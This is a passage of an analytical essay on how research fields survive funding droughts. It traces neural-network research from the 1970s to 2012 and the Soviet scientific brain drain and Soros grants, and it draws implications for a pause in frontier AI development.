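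Olazaran's study largely omits the 1970s, and it is harder to establish who paid for the research than where it took place. Fukushima worked for a broadcaster, which had an obvious interest in vision. University departments paid most of the other researchers.

Neural networks were relatively stronger in Europe than in the United States. In Britain, even Lighthill had approved of computer models of the nervous system. Longuet-Higgins supervised both David Willshaw and Geoffrey Hinton. Willshaw later worked with Christoph von der Malsburg in Germany to model how nerve fibres form orderly maps from one part of the brain to another.

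Some researchers left the field. David Marr published three papers on neural networks between 1969 and 1971, then moved to machine vision within symbolic AI. He had decided that describing neurons could not explain what the brain computes.

### The revival of the 1980s

Hinton finished his research at Edinburgh in the late 1970s and went to the University of California, San Diego, as a visiting researcher. In June 1979 he and Anderson organised a small conference in nearby La Jolla. Anderson told Olazaran that people were working on very similar things without knowing it. Rumelhart, who was at San Diego, also remembered these researchers as isolated from one another and almost invisible to other fields.

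In 1981 some of the San Diego researchers formed the Parallel Distributed Processing group. According to Cardon and colleagues, the group chose this name to avoid the bad reputation of "connectionism", the usual term for the neural-network approach. It eventually listed 16 members. Several, including Rumelhart, had come from symbolic research and were dissatisfied with how it handled common sense and perception. The group and a few outsiders also held small meetings about once a year until 1984. Jerome Feldman, who took part, likened them to a "revolutionary cell".

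In 1986 the group published two volumes of research, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams described a practical way to train networks with several layers. Their method, back-propagation, measures the error in the network's output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Others had worked out versions of the method, including Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974. Few people were still looking for such a method when Werbos described his, so the dispersal may have set the field back several years.

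The field grew very quickly after 1986. Olazaran reports that Rappa and Debackere, two researchers at MIT's business school, used a database of publications to estimate that it grew from 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A conference in 1985 had 60 participants, and one in 1987 had 1,500. DARPA commissioned a study, directed by Widrow, which led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months.

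Widrow was one of very few people active in both periods. In 1986 he went to a conference in Utah where a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963. Nobody in the room recognised him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. The field had regrouped by recruiting newcomers. Rappa and Debackere surveyed 700 neural-network researchers in 1990 and found that three quarters had entered the field since 1984.

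Probably little tacit knowledge from the 1960s survived. Hinton and Rumelhart could read the old papers, and Widrow's training rule had stayed in use in telephone equipment, but the teams that built the early machines had scattered. The 1980s revival is good evidence that an idea can survive for twenty years with few supporters, but much weaker evidence about whether a team's practical skills can.

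### The second lean period

In the late 1980s, Yann LeCun, a French researcher at Bell Laboratories, and his group used back-propagation to train a network to read handwritten postcodes on envelopes. Banks later used the technology to read the amounts on cheques, but LeCun's methods still went out of fashion. Cardon and colleagues write that from 1995 to 2007 institutional support was very rare and conferences rejected papers on neural networks.

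The main reason was competition from support-vector machines, which some of LeCun's colleagues at Bell Laboratories had presented in 1992. They did very well on small datasets, and their mathematics guaranteed that training would find the best solution of the kind being sought. Training a neural network might stop at a solution that was only better than others close to it, and reviewers repeatedly objected to this. One French computer vision researcher recalled that when LeCun visited his laboratory, its members had to make an effort to have lunch with him.

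When AT&T broke itself up in 1996, LeCun's researchers and the business that sold the cheque readers ended up in different companies. LeCun stayed with AT&T for some years and moved to New York University in 2003. Hinton had been at the University of Toronto since 1987, and Yoshua Bengio, who had spent time at Bell Laboratories, led a group in Montreal. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group worked at IDSIA, a small research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. In 1997 Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter published LSTM, a network design with a form of memory. Companies adopted it many years later for speech recognition and translation.

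Cardon and colleagues collected about 106,000 publications on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic AI, and used citations to compare the two fields' influence over time. By that measure, neural networks overtook symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, when their lean period was supposedly beginning.

The contradiction has two likely causes. The comparison was with symbolic AI, which was declining quickly, rather than with support-vector machines, which were the real competition by then. The search also picked up any publication that mentioned artificial neural networks, and many of these probably came from engineers and scientists who used the networks as a ready-made tool. The lean period therefore mainly affected people trying to improve neural networks and publish at the leading machine-learning conferences, and we can't tell from citations how many such people there were.

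### The CIFAR programme

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-running collaborations between researchers at different universities, started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019) reports that Hinton founded the programme and that Bengio and LeCun joined him. All three already had university posts, so CIFAR could support their collaboration without paying for entire laboratories.

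Its members included brain researchers as well as computer scientists, so neural networks were again being studied alongside the brain. The lecturers at CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) in Toronto included Hinton and Bengio, along with Bruno Olshausen, who spoke on biological vision, and Hugh Wilson, who spoke on what happens when each eye sees a different image.

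CIFAR's programmes run for five years and most are renewed at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. Federal and provincial governments provide much of the money, along with companies, foundations and individuals. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, the page for the neural-network programme under its current name, lists its first renewal in 2008, four years before the result that made the field famous.

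Cardon and colleagues write that only CIFAR supported the group. This can't be true of the whole lean period, because CIFAR's programme began nine years into it. Before that, universities and AT&T employed the main researchers, and the Lugano group was never part of the programme. CIFAR's more distinctive contribution was probably to give a few scattered professors a reason to meet regularly and plan together.

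When NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, turned down the neural-network researchers' papers in 2007, they organised their own meeting at a hotel in Vancouver and drove participants there. By then Hinton had also renamed the subject "deep learning", which had none of the old name's bad associations.

### From five laboratories to an industry

The expansion dates from October 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, one of Hinton's students, presented a network that labelled photographs with an error rate about ten percentage points lower than its nearest competitor's. Li Fei-Fei, a computer vision researcher at Stanford, asked LeCun whether it was fundamentally different from the networks he had invented in the 1980s. One person present remembered him replying that they were exactly the same. Within about a year, Google had bought the company that Hinton had formed with Krizhevsky and another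 student, Ilya Sutskever, and Facebook had hired LeCun.

Attendance at AI conferences fell after the boom of the 1980s and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* in Communications of the ACM. Very few people could train the newcomers. The French vision researcher recalled that before the breakthrough only "five laboratories in the world" could get deep networks to work, and that his own had tried and failed. This was one person's impression, but it is plausible. Although the published papers described the methods, competent specialists still couldn't make them work, much like the laboratories that tried to build Collins's laser.

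A handful of professors had trained many of the people companies first competed to hire, and those people then taught others. Sutskever went from Hinton's group to Google and then helped found OpenAI. Alex Graves studied with Schmidhuber, worked with Hinton in Toronto, and joined the London company DeepMind.

### What made survival possible?

The community first needed secure salaries. Grossberg, Kohonen, Hinton and Bengio could work on an unfashionable subject for years because they were professors, whose pay didn't depend on conferences accepting each paper. Younger researchers took a bigger risk, and the vision researcher remembered most people moving to support-vector machines because those were popular. Yet the field also needed people with less to lose by joining it, and Rappa and Debackere found that a disproportionately large share of its pioneers were graduate students.

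Other disciplines gave the researchers students, journals and a justification for their jobs. Someone who modelled memory in a psychology department did not have to convince AI researchers that neural networks would ever recognise speech. But researchers in physics, psychology and engineering went to different conferences, and they did not organise one of their own until 1979.

Patient funders helped, though they did not always know what they were supporting. AT&T wanted machines that could read cheques, and NHK had its own reasons to study vision. CIFAR came closest to deliberately supporting an unpopular idea.

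All this was enough only because the experiments were cheap. A salaried professor with two good students could do some of the best work in the world without asking anyone's permission. In the mid-1980s Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg spent a summer building NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. They trained it on 1,024 words in about 12 hours on a DEC VAX, a computer that many university departments owned. NETtalk got 95% of the sounds right in its training text and 78% in a passage it had not seen. Even in 2012, Krizhevsky trained his network in less than a week on just two graphics cards sold for computer games.

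### The survivorship objection

We know about these people because they turned out to be right. Other small groups have kept unpopular ideas going for decades, and most of them never won a Turing Award or had their history written. If twenty such groups were equally stubborn and only one succeeded, its story would look just like this one, and anyone who concluded from it that stubbornness leads to success would be wrong about the other nineteen.

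Douglas Lenat was as persistent as Hinton. From 1984 until his death in 2023, he worked on Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense as a huge set of logical rules, and he kept it funded for decades. Cardon and colleagues say that everyone in AI admired Cyc but no one used it. Rosenblatt spent part of the 1960s on a second unorthodox idea, that extracts of brain tissue could transfer memories from one rat to another. Other scientists could not reliably repeat such experiments, and researchers abandoned the idea.

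Persistence did little good for researchers who stayed with established methods after 2012. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied the years when deep neural networks were replacing older statistical methods, and found that persistent researchers could lose impact as the field changed. Leaving neural networks in the 1960s could also be a sensible choice. Widrow's filters became widely used in cheap modems, and SRI became a leading centre for robotics.

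The objection seriously weakens the claim that funders should expect persistence to be rewarded. It does less to weaken the claim that a small group can keep a line of research alive, since this one did. The second claim matters more for a pause in frontier AI, because the methods already work. But this is only one success. Fields that lost their know-how completely probably left no one to write about the loss, so we can't tell how often a small group is enough.

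### Could it happen again with very large computers?

A professor with two graphics cards cannot train a frontier model. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and no programme designed to support a few dozen professors could pay for that. If a pause closed the large projects, universities could not take them over as they took over neural-network research in the 1970s.

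If a pause limited the amount of computing used, small groups could still preserve much of the knowledge by training small models, studying existing ones and teaching students. Many thousands of people now understand the basic methods, so frontier AI wouldn't depend on five laboratories, as neural-network research did in 2005.

The skills most at risk are those that people can practise only on the largest training runs. They include keeping thousands of chips working together, noticing early when a run is going wrong, and judging whether a design that worked in a small model will work in a much bigger one. Companies that continued to serve existing models to customers would keep some of the engineers in practice. But nobody could confirm at small scale that what they remembered about large runs was still correct.

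Some of that knowledge would have gone out of date anyway. Rosenblatt's first perceptron used electric motors to turn the dials that set its weights, and whoever kept them running must have learned a lot that was never published. By the 1980s nobody needed that knowledge, because researchers could simulate the whole machine on an ordinary computer. If chips and software kept improving during a long pause, even returning engineers who had forgotten nothing would have to relearn part of their job.

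## Where did Soviet scientists go after 1991?

Russian scientists lost most of their funding at once, in almost every field, when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Neural-network researchers, by contrast, had lost their grants a few at a time, and most could find other work that was still funded. Dezhina and Graham (2002), in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*, put the number of Soviet researchers in 1990 at about 1.7 million. About 1.15 million worked in industrial and defence institutes, 311,000 in universities and 210,000 in the academies of sciences, which did most of the country's basic research. The state had paid for nearly all of this work.

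The new Russian government had more urgent problems than funding science. Striking miners and discontented soldiers could threaten it in a way that protesting physicists could not. The table shows how civilian science spending as a share of gross national product (GNP) and the number of people employed in research and development changed.

| Year | Civilian science spending, % of GNP | Research and development staff, % of 1990 level |
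|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.03 | 86.3 |
| 1992 | 0.54 | 78.9 |
| 1994 | 0.46 | 56.9 |
| 1996 | 0.34 | 51.0 |
| 1998 | 0.28 | 44.0 |
| 1999 | 0.32 | 44.9 |

Federal spending on civilian science fell to about a fifth of its 1990 level, partly because the economy was shrinking. Defence research, which had received about three quarters of all research money, also lost support quickly.

The share spent on science halved within a year, but staff numbers did not fall below half their 1990 level until 1997. Institute directors kept staff on by buying almost no new equipment, though they couldn't pay them properly. The average salary in science soon ranked tenth among eleven branches of the economy, above only culture and the arts.

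### Leaving science without leaving Russia

Most of the people who gave up research stayed in the country. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate, from a 1999 Russian book by Ushkalov and Malakha, that ten scientists left science for other jobs at home for every one who emigrated. In *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists*, Shiltsev (2025) estimates that during the 1990s and 2000s about half of Russia's researchers left the profession for business, education or technical services, while 5% emigrated permanently and 45% stayed active in their fields. These figures imply the same ratio, but they may not be independent confirmation, since he could be drawing on the same Russian research.

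The tenfold ratio is very rough. Nobody counted the people who left science but stayed in the country, and estimates of emigration for 1993–1996 alone run from 7,000 to 40,000. Still, internal brain drain was much larger than emigration, because a scientist who wanted to emigrate usually needed a foreign contact or a right to settle abroad, whereas anyone could look for work in the new private economy.

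Many people left science without resigning. Dezhina and Graham describe "ghost members", who stayed on an institute's staff but earned their living elsewhere. This suited the directors, who could keep their staff numbers up without paying a living wage. According to one anecdotal estimate, only about 10% of researchers were working full time in science. Shiltsev's figure of 45% who stayed active is compatible with that, because many of those 45% got by on short foreign contracts or second jobs.

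The figure of 44.9% for 1999 therefore overstates how much of the workforce was still doing research.

### How many emigrated?

For 1993–1996, the lowest estimates put emigration at about 7,000 researchers and the highest at 30,000 to 40,000. No survey covered the whole country, and the partial surveys gave very different results.

Researchers who went abroad on contract probably account for much of the gap. Russia's Ministry of Science counted only permanent emigrants, and found about 2,000 a year between 1991 and 1996. That would make 8,000 for 1993–1996, close to the low estimate. In 1997 and 1998, about 1,000 researchers a year left for good, while another 4,000 to 5,000 a year were working abroad on contract. If contract work was as common earlier, including it would raise the 1993–1996 total to between 24,000 and 28,000. This calculation counts someone who worked abroad for three years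 three times, so it shows only that the total depends heavily on whether contract workers are included.

Other estimates differ even more. Physics Today's *Is Russian science healthy* cites independent reports that at least 80,000 people emigrated in the early 1990s alone, though that figure may include anyone with scientific training. Shiltsev's total for two decades is only 15,000 to 20,000, but he counts permanent moves.

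Scientists who went abroad often did not know whether they were visiting or emigrating. A physicist might spend three months at a foreign laboratory, go back there on a two-year fellowship and eventually settle. Shiltsev estimates that there were about three temporary visits for each long-term move. Counting emigrants during their first year abroad would therefore miss people who settled later, while counting every visitor would include many who went home.

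### Four waves of emigration

Dezhina and Graham divide the emigration into four waves with approximate boundaries. Dezhina had earlier counted three waves in *Brain Drain and New Mechanisms of Funding in Russian Science*.

| Period | Main fields | Age or career stage | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | Leading scientists in various fields, alongside ethnic emigration | Already well known abroad | Germany and Israel took about 80% of all emigrants, many of whom later moved to the United States |
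| 1992–1993 | Physics and mathematics (over half), then biology and chemistry | Typically men of 31 to 45 with doctorates | Germany, Israel and the United States, in that order |
| 1994–1998 | Biology, computer science and programming | Many graduate students and young researchers | Partly American graduate schools |
| From 1999 | Not specified | Often people who had just finished a Russian doctorate | Many moved back and forth between Russia and foreign laboratories |

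Not every scientist who left Russia continued in science abroad. About 70% of the researchers in the first wave did, compared with only 20–40% of those who emigrated in 1992 and 1993, when the outflow was greatest. Dezhina and Graham do not explain the difference. It may be partly because the famous scientists of the first wave could often arrange a post before they left, while people who moved to Israel or Germany because of family origins could settle there without a research job, and might never find one.

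Foreign demand also affected which researchers could leave. Although conditions in Russian physics institutes had hardly improved, fewer physicists, mathematicians and chemists emigrated after 1994, mostly because other countries, especially the United States, wanted fewer of them.

Particle physicists had an advantage because many already knew their future employers. Soviet institutes had worked with foreign laboratories since the 1970s, including CERN in Geneva and Fermilab near Chicago. Shiltsev estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 specialists in particle and nuclear physics and related subjects emigrated, or 5–7% of the world's researchers in those fields. Physicists from the former Soviet Union later made up a similar share of newly elected fellows in the relevant divisions of the American Physical Society. Many emigrants therefore did very well, but the fellowship figures leave out those who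 couldn't find a post.

### Which mathematicians left?

Mathematicians are easier to follow, because the American Mathematical Society's database of papers gives each author a unique number. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, combined this database with citation records and a register of who supervised whose doctorate. They found 12,224 Soviet mathematicians active between 1970 and 1989. After 1992, 1,051 of them, or about 9%, published mainly from outside the former Soviet Union. Of these, 336 went to the United States, 122 to Israel and 78 to the United Kingdom.

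The most productive Soviet mathematicians were the most likely to leave. Those who later moved to the United States had published an average of 17.8 papers between 1978 and 1991, compared with 14.6 for those who moved elsewhere and 8.1 for those who stayed. The emigrants had also worked in more fields. About 40% of those who went to the United States had first published after 1980, against 49% of those who stayed, so they were not especially young.

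These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Borjas and Doran could identify emigrants only if they published after 1992, so anyone who left to work in a bank, for example, is missing from the 1,051. The group counted as staying also includes people who had retired or gone into business. Citations to their earlier papers differ even more, averaging 185 for those who went to the United States and 25 for those who stayed. But these counts include citations made long after the move, when Western mathematicians had got to know the emigrants and their work. Still, a twofold difference in papers is too large to dismiss, and it fits Dezhina and Graham's account of a first wave of well-known scientists.

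### Why American mathematics did not grow in proportion

Borjas and Doran could test whether the arrival of several hundred excellent Soviet mathematicians helped American mathematics because the two countries had specialised in different fields. In 1936 a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign journals, and Soviet mathematicians then published almost entirely in Soviet journals. By the late 1980s, differential equations accounted for nearly 18% of Soviet mathematics papers. The two most popular American fields were statistics and operations research, which Soviet mathematicians largely neglected. After 1992, American mathematicians therefore gained many new colleagues and rivals in some fields and hardly any in others.

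Borjas and Doran compared how the output of these two groups changed, using a form of difference-in-differences. Their equation is roughly:

*papers in a year = the person's usual output + the general level that year + the effect of experience + θ × overlap × after*

Here *after* is 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before. *Overlap* measures how closely the mathematician's earlier mix of fields matched the Soviet mix, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for a perfect match. The estimate of θ was −0.13, so a perfect match reduced a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over the 17 years to 2008. A positive θ would have suggested that the new ideas helped the Americans best placed to use them.

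The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers in those years, so Borjas and Doran describe the loss as a fall of about a third. But almost nobody's work matched the Soviet pattern closely enough to lose that much. Among the ten Americans who had published the most, the highest correlation with the Soviet pattern was 0.63. The average doctoral supervisor's correlation was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 of a paper over the whole period. Serious harm was mostly limited to specialists in Soviet-style fields.

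The harm fell mainly on early-career mathematicians. Those in the affected fields became much more likely to stop publishing, and those at universities that hired an emigrant were about ten percentage points more likely to move to another institution. Mathematicians who left these universities usually went to institutions with weaker research records.

Borjas and Doran then used mathematicians' careers before 1992 to predict how much they would publish from 1992 to 1999.

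| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet emigrants in the United States | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The total was slightly below the prediction by this method and slightly above it by a second method, which covered the years to 2008. Neither difference was statistically significant. The predictions are also crude. The one for the least affected group was 28% below what its members actually published, and the emigrants' 371 papers can't have displaced 1,000 American papers one for one. Mathematicians who had stayed in Russia were now also competing for space in Western journals, which may explain part of the gap.

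Total output did not rise, mainly because the number of research jobs hardly changed. Mathematics departments that awarded doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. At the leading departments the number fell. When a university gives an existing post to a brilliant emigrant, it gains only the difference between the emigrant's work and that of the person it would otherwise have hired. That person may go to a college with a heavy teaching load, or to Wall Street. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, but all of them refused.

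Some Americans did benefit. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, was finally able to help. American mathematicians' citations of old Soviet papers also rose to about 40% above the earlier trend. Translations of many of these papers had been available for years, but it evidently helped to have a colleague nearby who knew which ones to read. Americans who wrote papers with emigrants avoided the decline in highly cited work that others in the same fields suffered.

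Borjas and Doran (2014), in *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, found that many American mathematicians moved away from the topics that the Soviets favoured, and that new doctoral students avoided them. These choices suggest that the Americans thought competition from the Soviets mattered more than their new ideas. This evidence doesn't depend on counting papers, which is a poor way to measure the value of mathematics because one important theorem could outweigh a hundred routine ones.

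### The recovery from 1999

In 1999 the Russian government gave science all the money it had promised, for the first time since the Soviet collapse. The number of researchers rose by 0.8%, after falling throughout the decade. Government institutes and private companies gained researchers, but universities continued to lose them. Some of the new money was for defence. Foreign grants, notably from the financier George Soros, had helped many laboratories survive until then.

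Russian science had survived but not regrouped. Total staff was still less than half its 1990 size, and researchers earned $60 to $90 a month. The physicist Zhores Alferov shared the Nobel Prize in 2000, which greatly improved morale, but his prize-winning work was about 20 years old.

The age of the workforce was harder to repair than its size, because grants could not quickly produce researchers with fifteen years of experience. Between 1994 and 1998, the share of researchers in their thirties fell from 24% to 18%, and the share under 29 fell from 9.2% to 7.7%. People in their thirties would normally be starting to run their own groups, and would replace the older professors within a decade or two. The government and foreign foundations created grants for young scientists, and some programmes accepted applicants up to age 40 because so few researchers were in mid-career.

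Between 1992 and 1999, the number of graduate students grew by 40% in physics and mathematics and by 80% in biology. But only about a quarter of all graduate students had a chance to do research, and none of the government's priority fields had enough modern equipment. In 2000, Dezhina surveyed students at centres run jointly by universities and the Academy of Sciences. Of those who had decided to become scientists, 65% said they would like to work abroad.

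Dezhina and Graham found that emigrants came back only in isolated cases. Quite a few of those who did return went into management or programming, so they did not replace the researchers who had left.

Publication records suggest more movement in both directions. *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia* (2020) tracked researchers through the addresses on their papers. Shiltsev reports from these data that in 2000, for every 1,000 publishing researchers in Russia, about 21 left and 13 arrived. The arrivals may include foreigners and Russians returning from a fellowship, so they do not show that the emigrants of 1992 were returning. The net loss was also worse in 2000 than in any other year from 1998 to 2018, which weakens the case for a recovery. However, papers appear some time after people move, and the method misses anyone who stopped publishing.

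By the mid-2010s emigration had slowed considerably. Shiltsev thinks the emigrants helped keep Russian physics going by supervising students jointly with former colleagues and getting them access to equipment. But these links were useful only while governments allowed them.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, scholars left both countries in large numbers. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) found an immediate surge in departures, followed by a sustained and accelerating outflow. Russian scholars also collaborated much less with their traditional Western partners. CISRus' *Russian Scientists in the USA* (2025) notes that the emigrants of the 1990s were mainly natural scientists seeking enough stability to continue their research, while many of those who left because of the war came from the humanities and social sciences. The later departures have political causes and do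 not show that the 1990s recovery would have failed anyway, but a field that had taken two decades to stabilise was losing people again.

### How closely does this resemble a pause in frontier AI?

Pay is the biggest difference between the Soviet case and a pause in AI research. Russian research salaries fell below what people needed to live on, which is probably why so many took any job they could find. A frontier AI developer could keep paying its staff well during a pause, at least while it had revenue from existing products, so the ten-to-one estimate is a poor guide to how many would leave research. But in a 2000 survey of Russian researchers, while more than half gave low salaries as a reason for emigrating, about 30% mentioned a lack of equipment and a similar share mentioned poor career prospects. AI researchers whose employer had stopped all large training runs could have both of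 those complaints even on full salaries.

Russian scientists could legally do the same work abroad, so their case is more like a pause in one country than a worldwide one. The comparison is still imperfect, because a mathematician needed little more than a desk and a library, while someone who trains frontier models needs an employer with thousands of chips. The supply of chips would limit how many of these researchers another country could usefully employ. Companies can create research posts much faster than universities can, but they can't immediately get the chips for them, so the researchers could end up competing for a fixed resource, as the mathematicians did.

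For most of the 1990s the Russian government promised science more money than it delivered, so researchers who stayed because next year's budget looked better were usually disappointed. People left throughout the decade rather than in a single rush. A research pause with no end date creates similar uncertainty. If regulators kept extending a pause by a few months, researchers might also leave gradually, whereas a fixed end date they trusted would give them a reason to wait.

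Other employers competed hardest for the best-known Russian scientists, and demand for the rest depended on their field. If the same pattern held in frontier AI, where demand for researchers is stronger, a developer would lose some of its most capable researchers first, so the number of departures would understate the damage.

A count could also miss people who were still employed but no longer practising their specialty. A company might move the engineers who train its models to customer products for two years and report that it had kept all of them, though none had worked on a large training run in that time.

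## What keeps researchers in place when money runs short?

In December 1992, a year after the Soviet Union broke up, the financier George Soros announced that he would spend $100 million over two years on scientists in the former Soviet republics. Physics Today reported that he called his plan a "Noah's ark" for the best of them. He wanted to pay out the first money quickly, because some scientists were earning as little as $7 a month and others were no longer being paid.

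George Soros's International Science Foundation began by giving $500 in cash, about a year's salary, to any basic scientist who applied and had published at least three papers since 1988 in international journals or the better Soviet ones. Applicants had to sign a statement that they intended to spend most of 1993 on their research, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and had worked abroad for no more than three months that year. Nobody checked what they did afterwards. The foundation paid the grants within four months of announcing them, and more than 28,000 scientists received one.

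The foundation also gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 research teams led by the strongest applicants. Together the two schemes cost around $16 million, a small part of the $250 million or more that Soros reportedly spent through the foundation by 1997. Choosing individual projects took far more effort. Webb's *Societies Aid In Large Scale Effort To Support Russian Science* describes a later round in which panels from American scientific societies and more than 200 American and European scientists reviewed proposals. About 900 projects were due to share $45 million to $50 million, or a little over $50,000 each.

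Choosing scientists by counting their papers is crude, but it made the effect of the cash unusually easy to measure, as the economist Ina Ganguli showed in *Saving Soviet Science* (2011).

### Just above and just below the cutoff

Ganguli compared scientists who had only just qualified for the $500 with scientists who had only just missed it. Comparing all recipients with all non-recipients would have been misleading, because scientists with three recent papers were already more active than those with one and would probably have published more in later years without the money.

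Suppose two physicists in Moscow each published two papers in 1992, but only one qualified for the grant because her previous paper appeared in 1988 and his in 1987. That one-year difference is a poor guide to who is the better physicist, so if people like her do better after 1993 than people like him, the grant is the most likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

Ganguli found 543 scientists who had just qualified and 386 who had just missed. The two groups had published about the same number of papers before 1987, worked in similar fields and had started their careers at about the same time. But many people who qualified never applied. Only 26% of those just above the cutoff appear as grantees in her data, and so do 11% of those just below it, partly because of errors in matching names. Qualifying therefore raised the chance of having a grant by only 15 percentage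 points. To find the effect of the grant itself, she had to scale up the difference between the groups:

*effect of a grant = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the share of people with a grant*

Between 1998 and 2002, 55.4% of scientists just above the cutoff published at least one paper, compared with 49.5% of those just below. Dividing the 5.9-point difference by 14.8 points gives an effect of about 40 percentage points. Ganguli's full estimate, based on 2,602 scientists whose earliest qualifying paper dated from 1983 to 1991, was 41 points. It adjusted for the fact that those with more recent papers tended to publish more.

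The division multiplies both real and chance differences by almost seven. The estimate's standard error was 17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be below 10 points or above 70.

Sorting people by the dates of their papers could also have created a difference even if the grants did nothing. Ganguli checked this by comparing scientists on either side of a four-paper threshold, all of whom qualified for the money, and found no jump in later publications. She also repeated the original comparison for a period ten years earlier, when there were no grants, and again found no effect.

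### Who stayed and who emigrated?

The table shows the average for scientists just below the cutoff, followed by Ganguli's estimates of how much a grant changed it. She counted scientists as still in research if they published anything in the period, whether in Russia or abroad. An asterisk marks estimates not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Outcome | Just below the cutoff | Effect, everyone | Effect outside Moscow | Effect in Moscow |
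|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | +3.6 | +1.4* |
| Still in research, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points* | +38 points | −54 points* |
| Still in research, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | +62 points | −5 points* |
| Emigrated after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points* | +4 points* | −32 points |

A grant more than doubled the number of papers that a scientist near the cutoff published. Ganguli calculated that Soros had paid about $100 for each extra paper by these scientists. The programme as a whole probably paid more per extra paper, since many recipients had well over three papers and some would have carried on without a grant.

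The money lasted about a year, but its effect on publications lasted much longer, peaking in 1999 and 2000 and fading by 2005 and 2006. The money may have supported researchers through the worst period, until their institutes could pay them again, or kept them from losing touch with colleagues. It may also have persuaded them that more foreign money would follow. A chemist wrote to Soros that the $500 would make it possible to "survive at least during a year in science", and warned that any break from scientific work would cause great problems later.

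The grants kept people in research outside Moscow, but there is no sign that they did so in the capital. Moscow had a higher cost of living, better-paid jobs outside science and more foreign organisations offering help, so $500 was less likely to persuade someone to stay in research. In a second analysis, Ganguli followed the scientists closest to the cutoff over time and again found a larger effect outside Moscow. Scientists there who qualified published 37% more than those who just missed the cutoff, even though most who qualified never received a grant.

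Emigration shows the opposite pattern, with an effect only in Moscow. Ganguli thinks this is because Muscovites lived near the embassies and the main international airport, so they could leave more easily. For scientists who could no longer live on a Russian salary, the grant may have removed the immediate need to emigrate.

The Moscow result is a plausible lead, but a fall of 32 points is too large to take literally. Only about 10% of the scientists just below the cutoff who were still publishing had emigrated. Even if all of them had come from Moscow, the emigration rate there would have been only about 25%, by a rough calculation. Ganguli also counted as an emigrant anyone who had published with a foreign address, which would include some long-term visitors and miss people who moved abroad and gave up research. The abstract of *Saving Soviet Science*, which Ganguli published in 2017, repeated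 that the grants had more than doubled publications and kept people in science, but did not mention emigration.

These estimates apply to established scientists with modest records, most of whom had been publishing for about 17 years. Foreign universities wanted other scientists more. *Who Leaves and Who Stays*, Ganguli's study of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, found that emigrants were younger, more often men and more productive than those who remained. We can't assume that a year's salary would have kept the emigrants too.

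### Money for teams

The leader of each winning team could name up to four colleagues to share the $1,000, with a limit of $300 each. To prevent corruption, the foundation excluded administrative superiors and close relatives. It chose the leaders by the standing of the journals that had published their three best papers.

Each field had too few team leaders to compare people on either side of a cutoff, so Ganguli matched each leader with a similar scientist who had a slightly lower score. The leaders later published about 8% more than their matches and were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate.

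Ganguli suggests that the grant kept the leader's laboratory productive during the crisis, which made it easier to find a post abroad later. The grant may also have freed the leader to attend conferences and meet foreign colleagues. Another possible explanation is that the winners had slightly better publication records and would have attracted more foreign offers even without the grant. The matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it, so the emigration result is weaker evidence than the comparison around the three-paper cutoff.

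The grants seem to have kept some junior team members in place for a few years, while making it easier for their leaders to leave. The records don't list the junior members, so Ganguli looked at 456 people who had written with a team leader or with one of the matched scientists, and had published only one paper before the grants. Co-authors of leaders who won grants were 12 percentage points more likely to publish between 1994 and 1997. By 1998–2002 the difference had disappeared.

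George Soros meant his support for Russian science to be temporary. *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*, by Gwynne, reports that he cut back the foundation's work about three years after setting it up. He had hoped that other donors would take over with more permanent grants, but they had not.

### Paying former weapons scientists

Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to hostile states or terrorists. They responded with several programmes, including the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

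In 2002 and 2003, Ball and Gerber surveyed Russian scientists about Western assistance. According to Ganguli's summary, the programmes appeared to make scientists less likely to work for hostile states or groups. However, the survey measured only what scientists said they would do, and those who hoped for another Western grant had good reason not to express interest in working for a hostile government. The programmes may also have attracted people who already preferred to work with the West.

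Records of actual moves can't settle the question either. Carrigan found that unemployed weapons scientists never left for hostile states in large numbers, which could mean that the programmes worked or that few would have left even without them.

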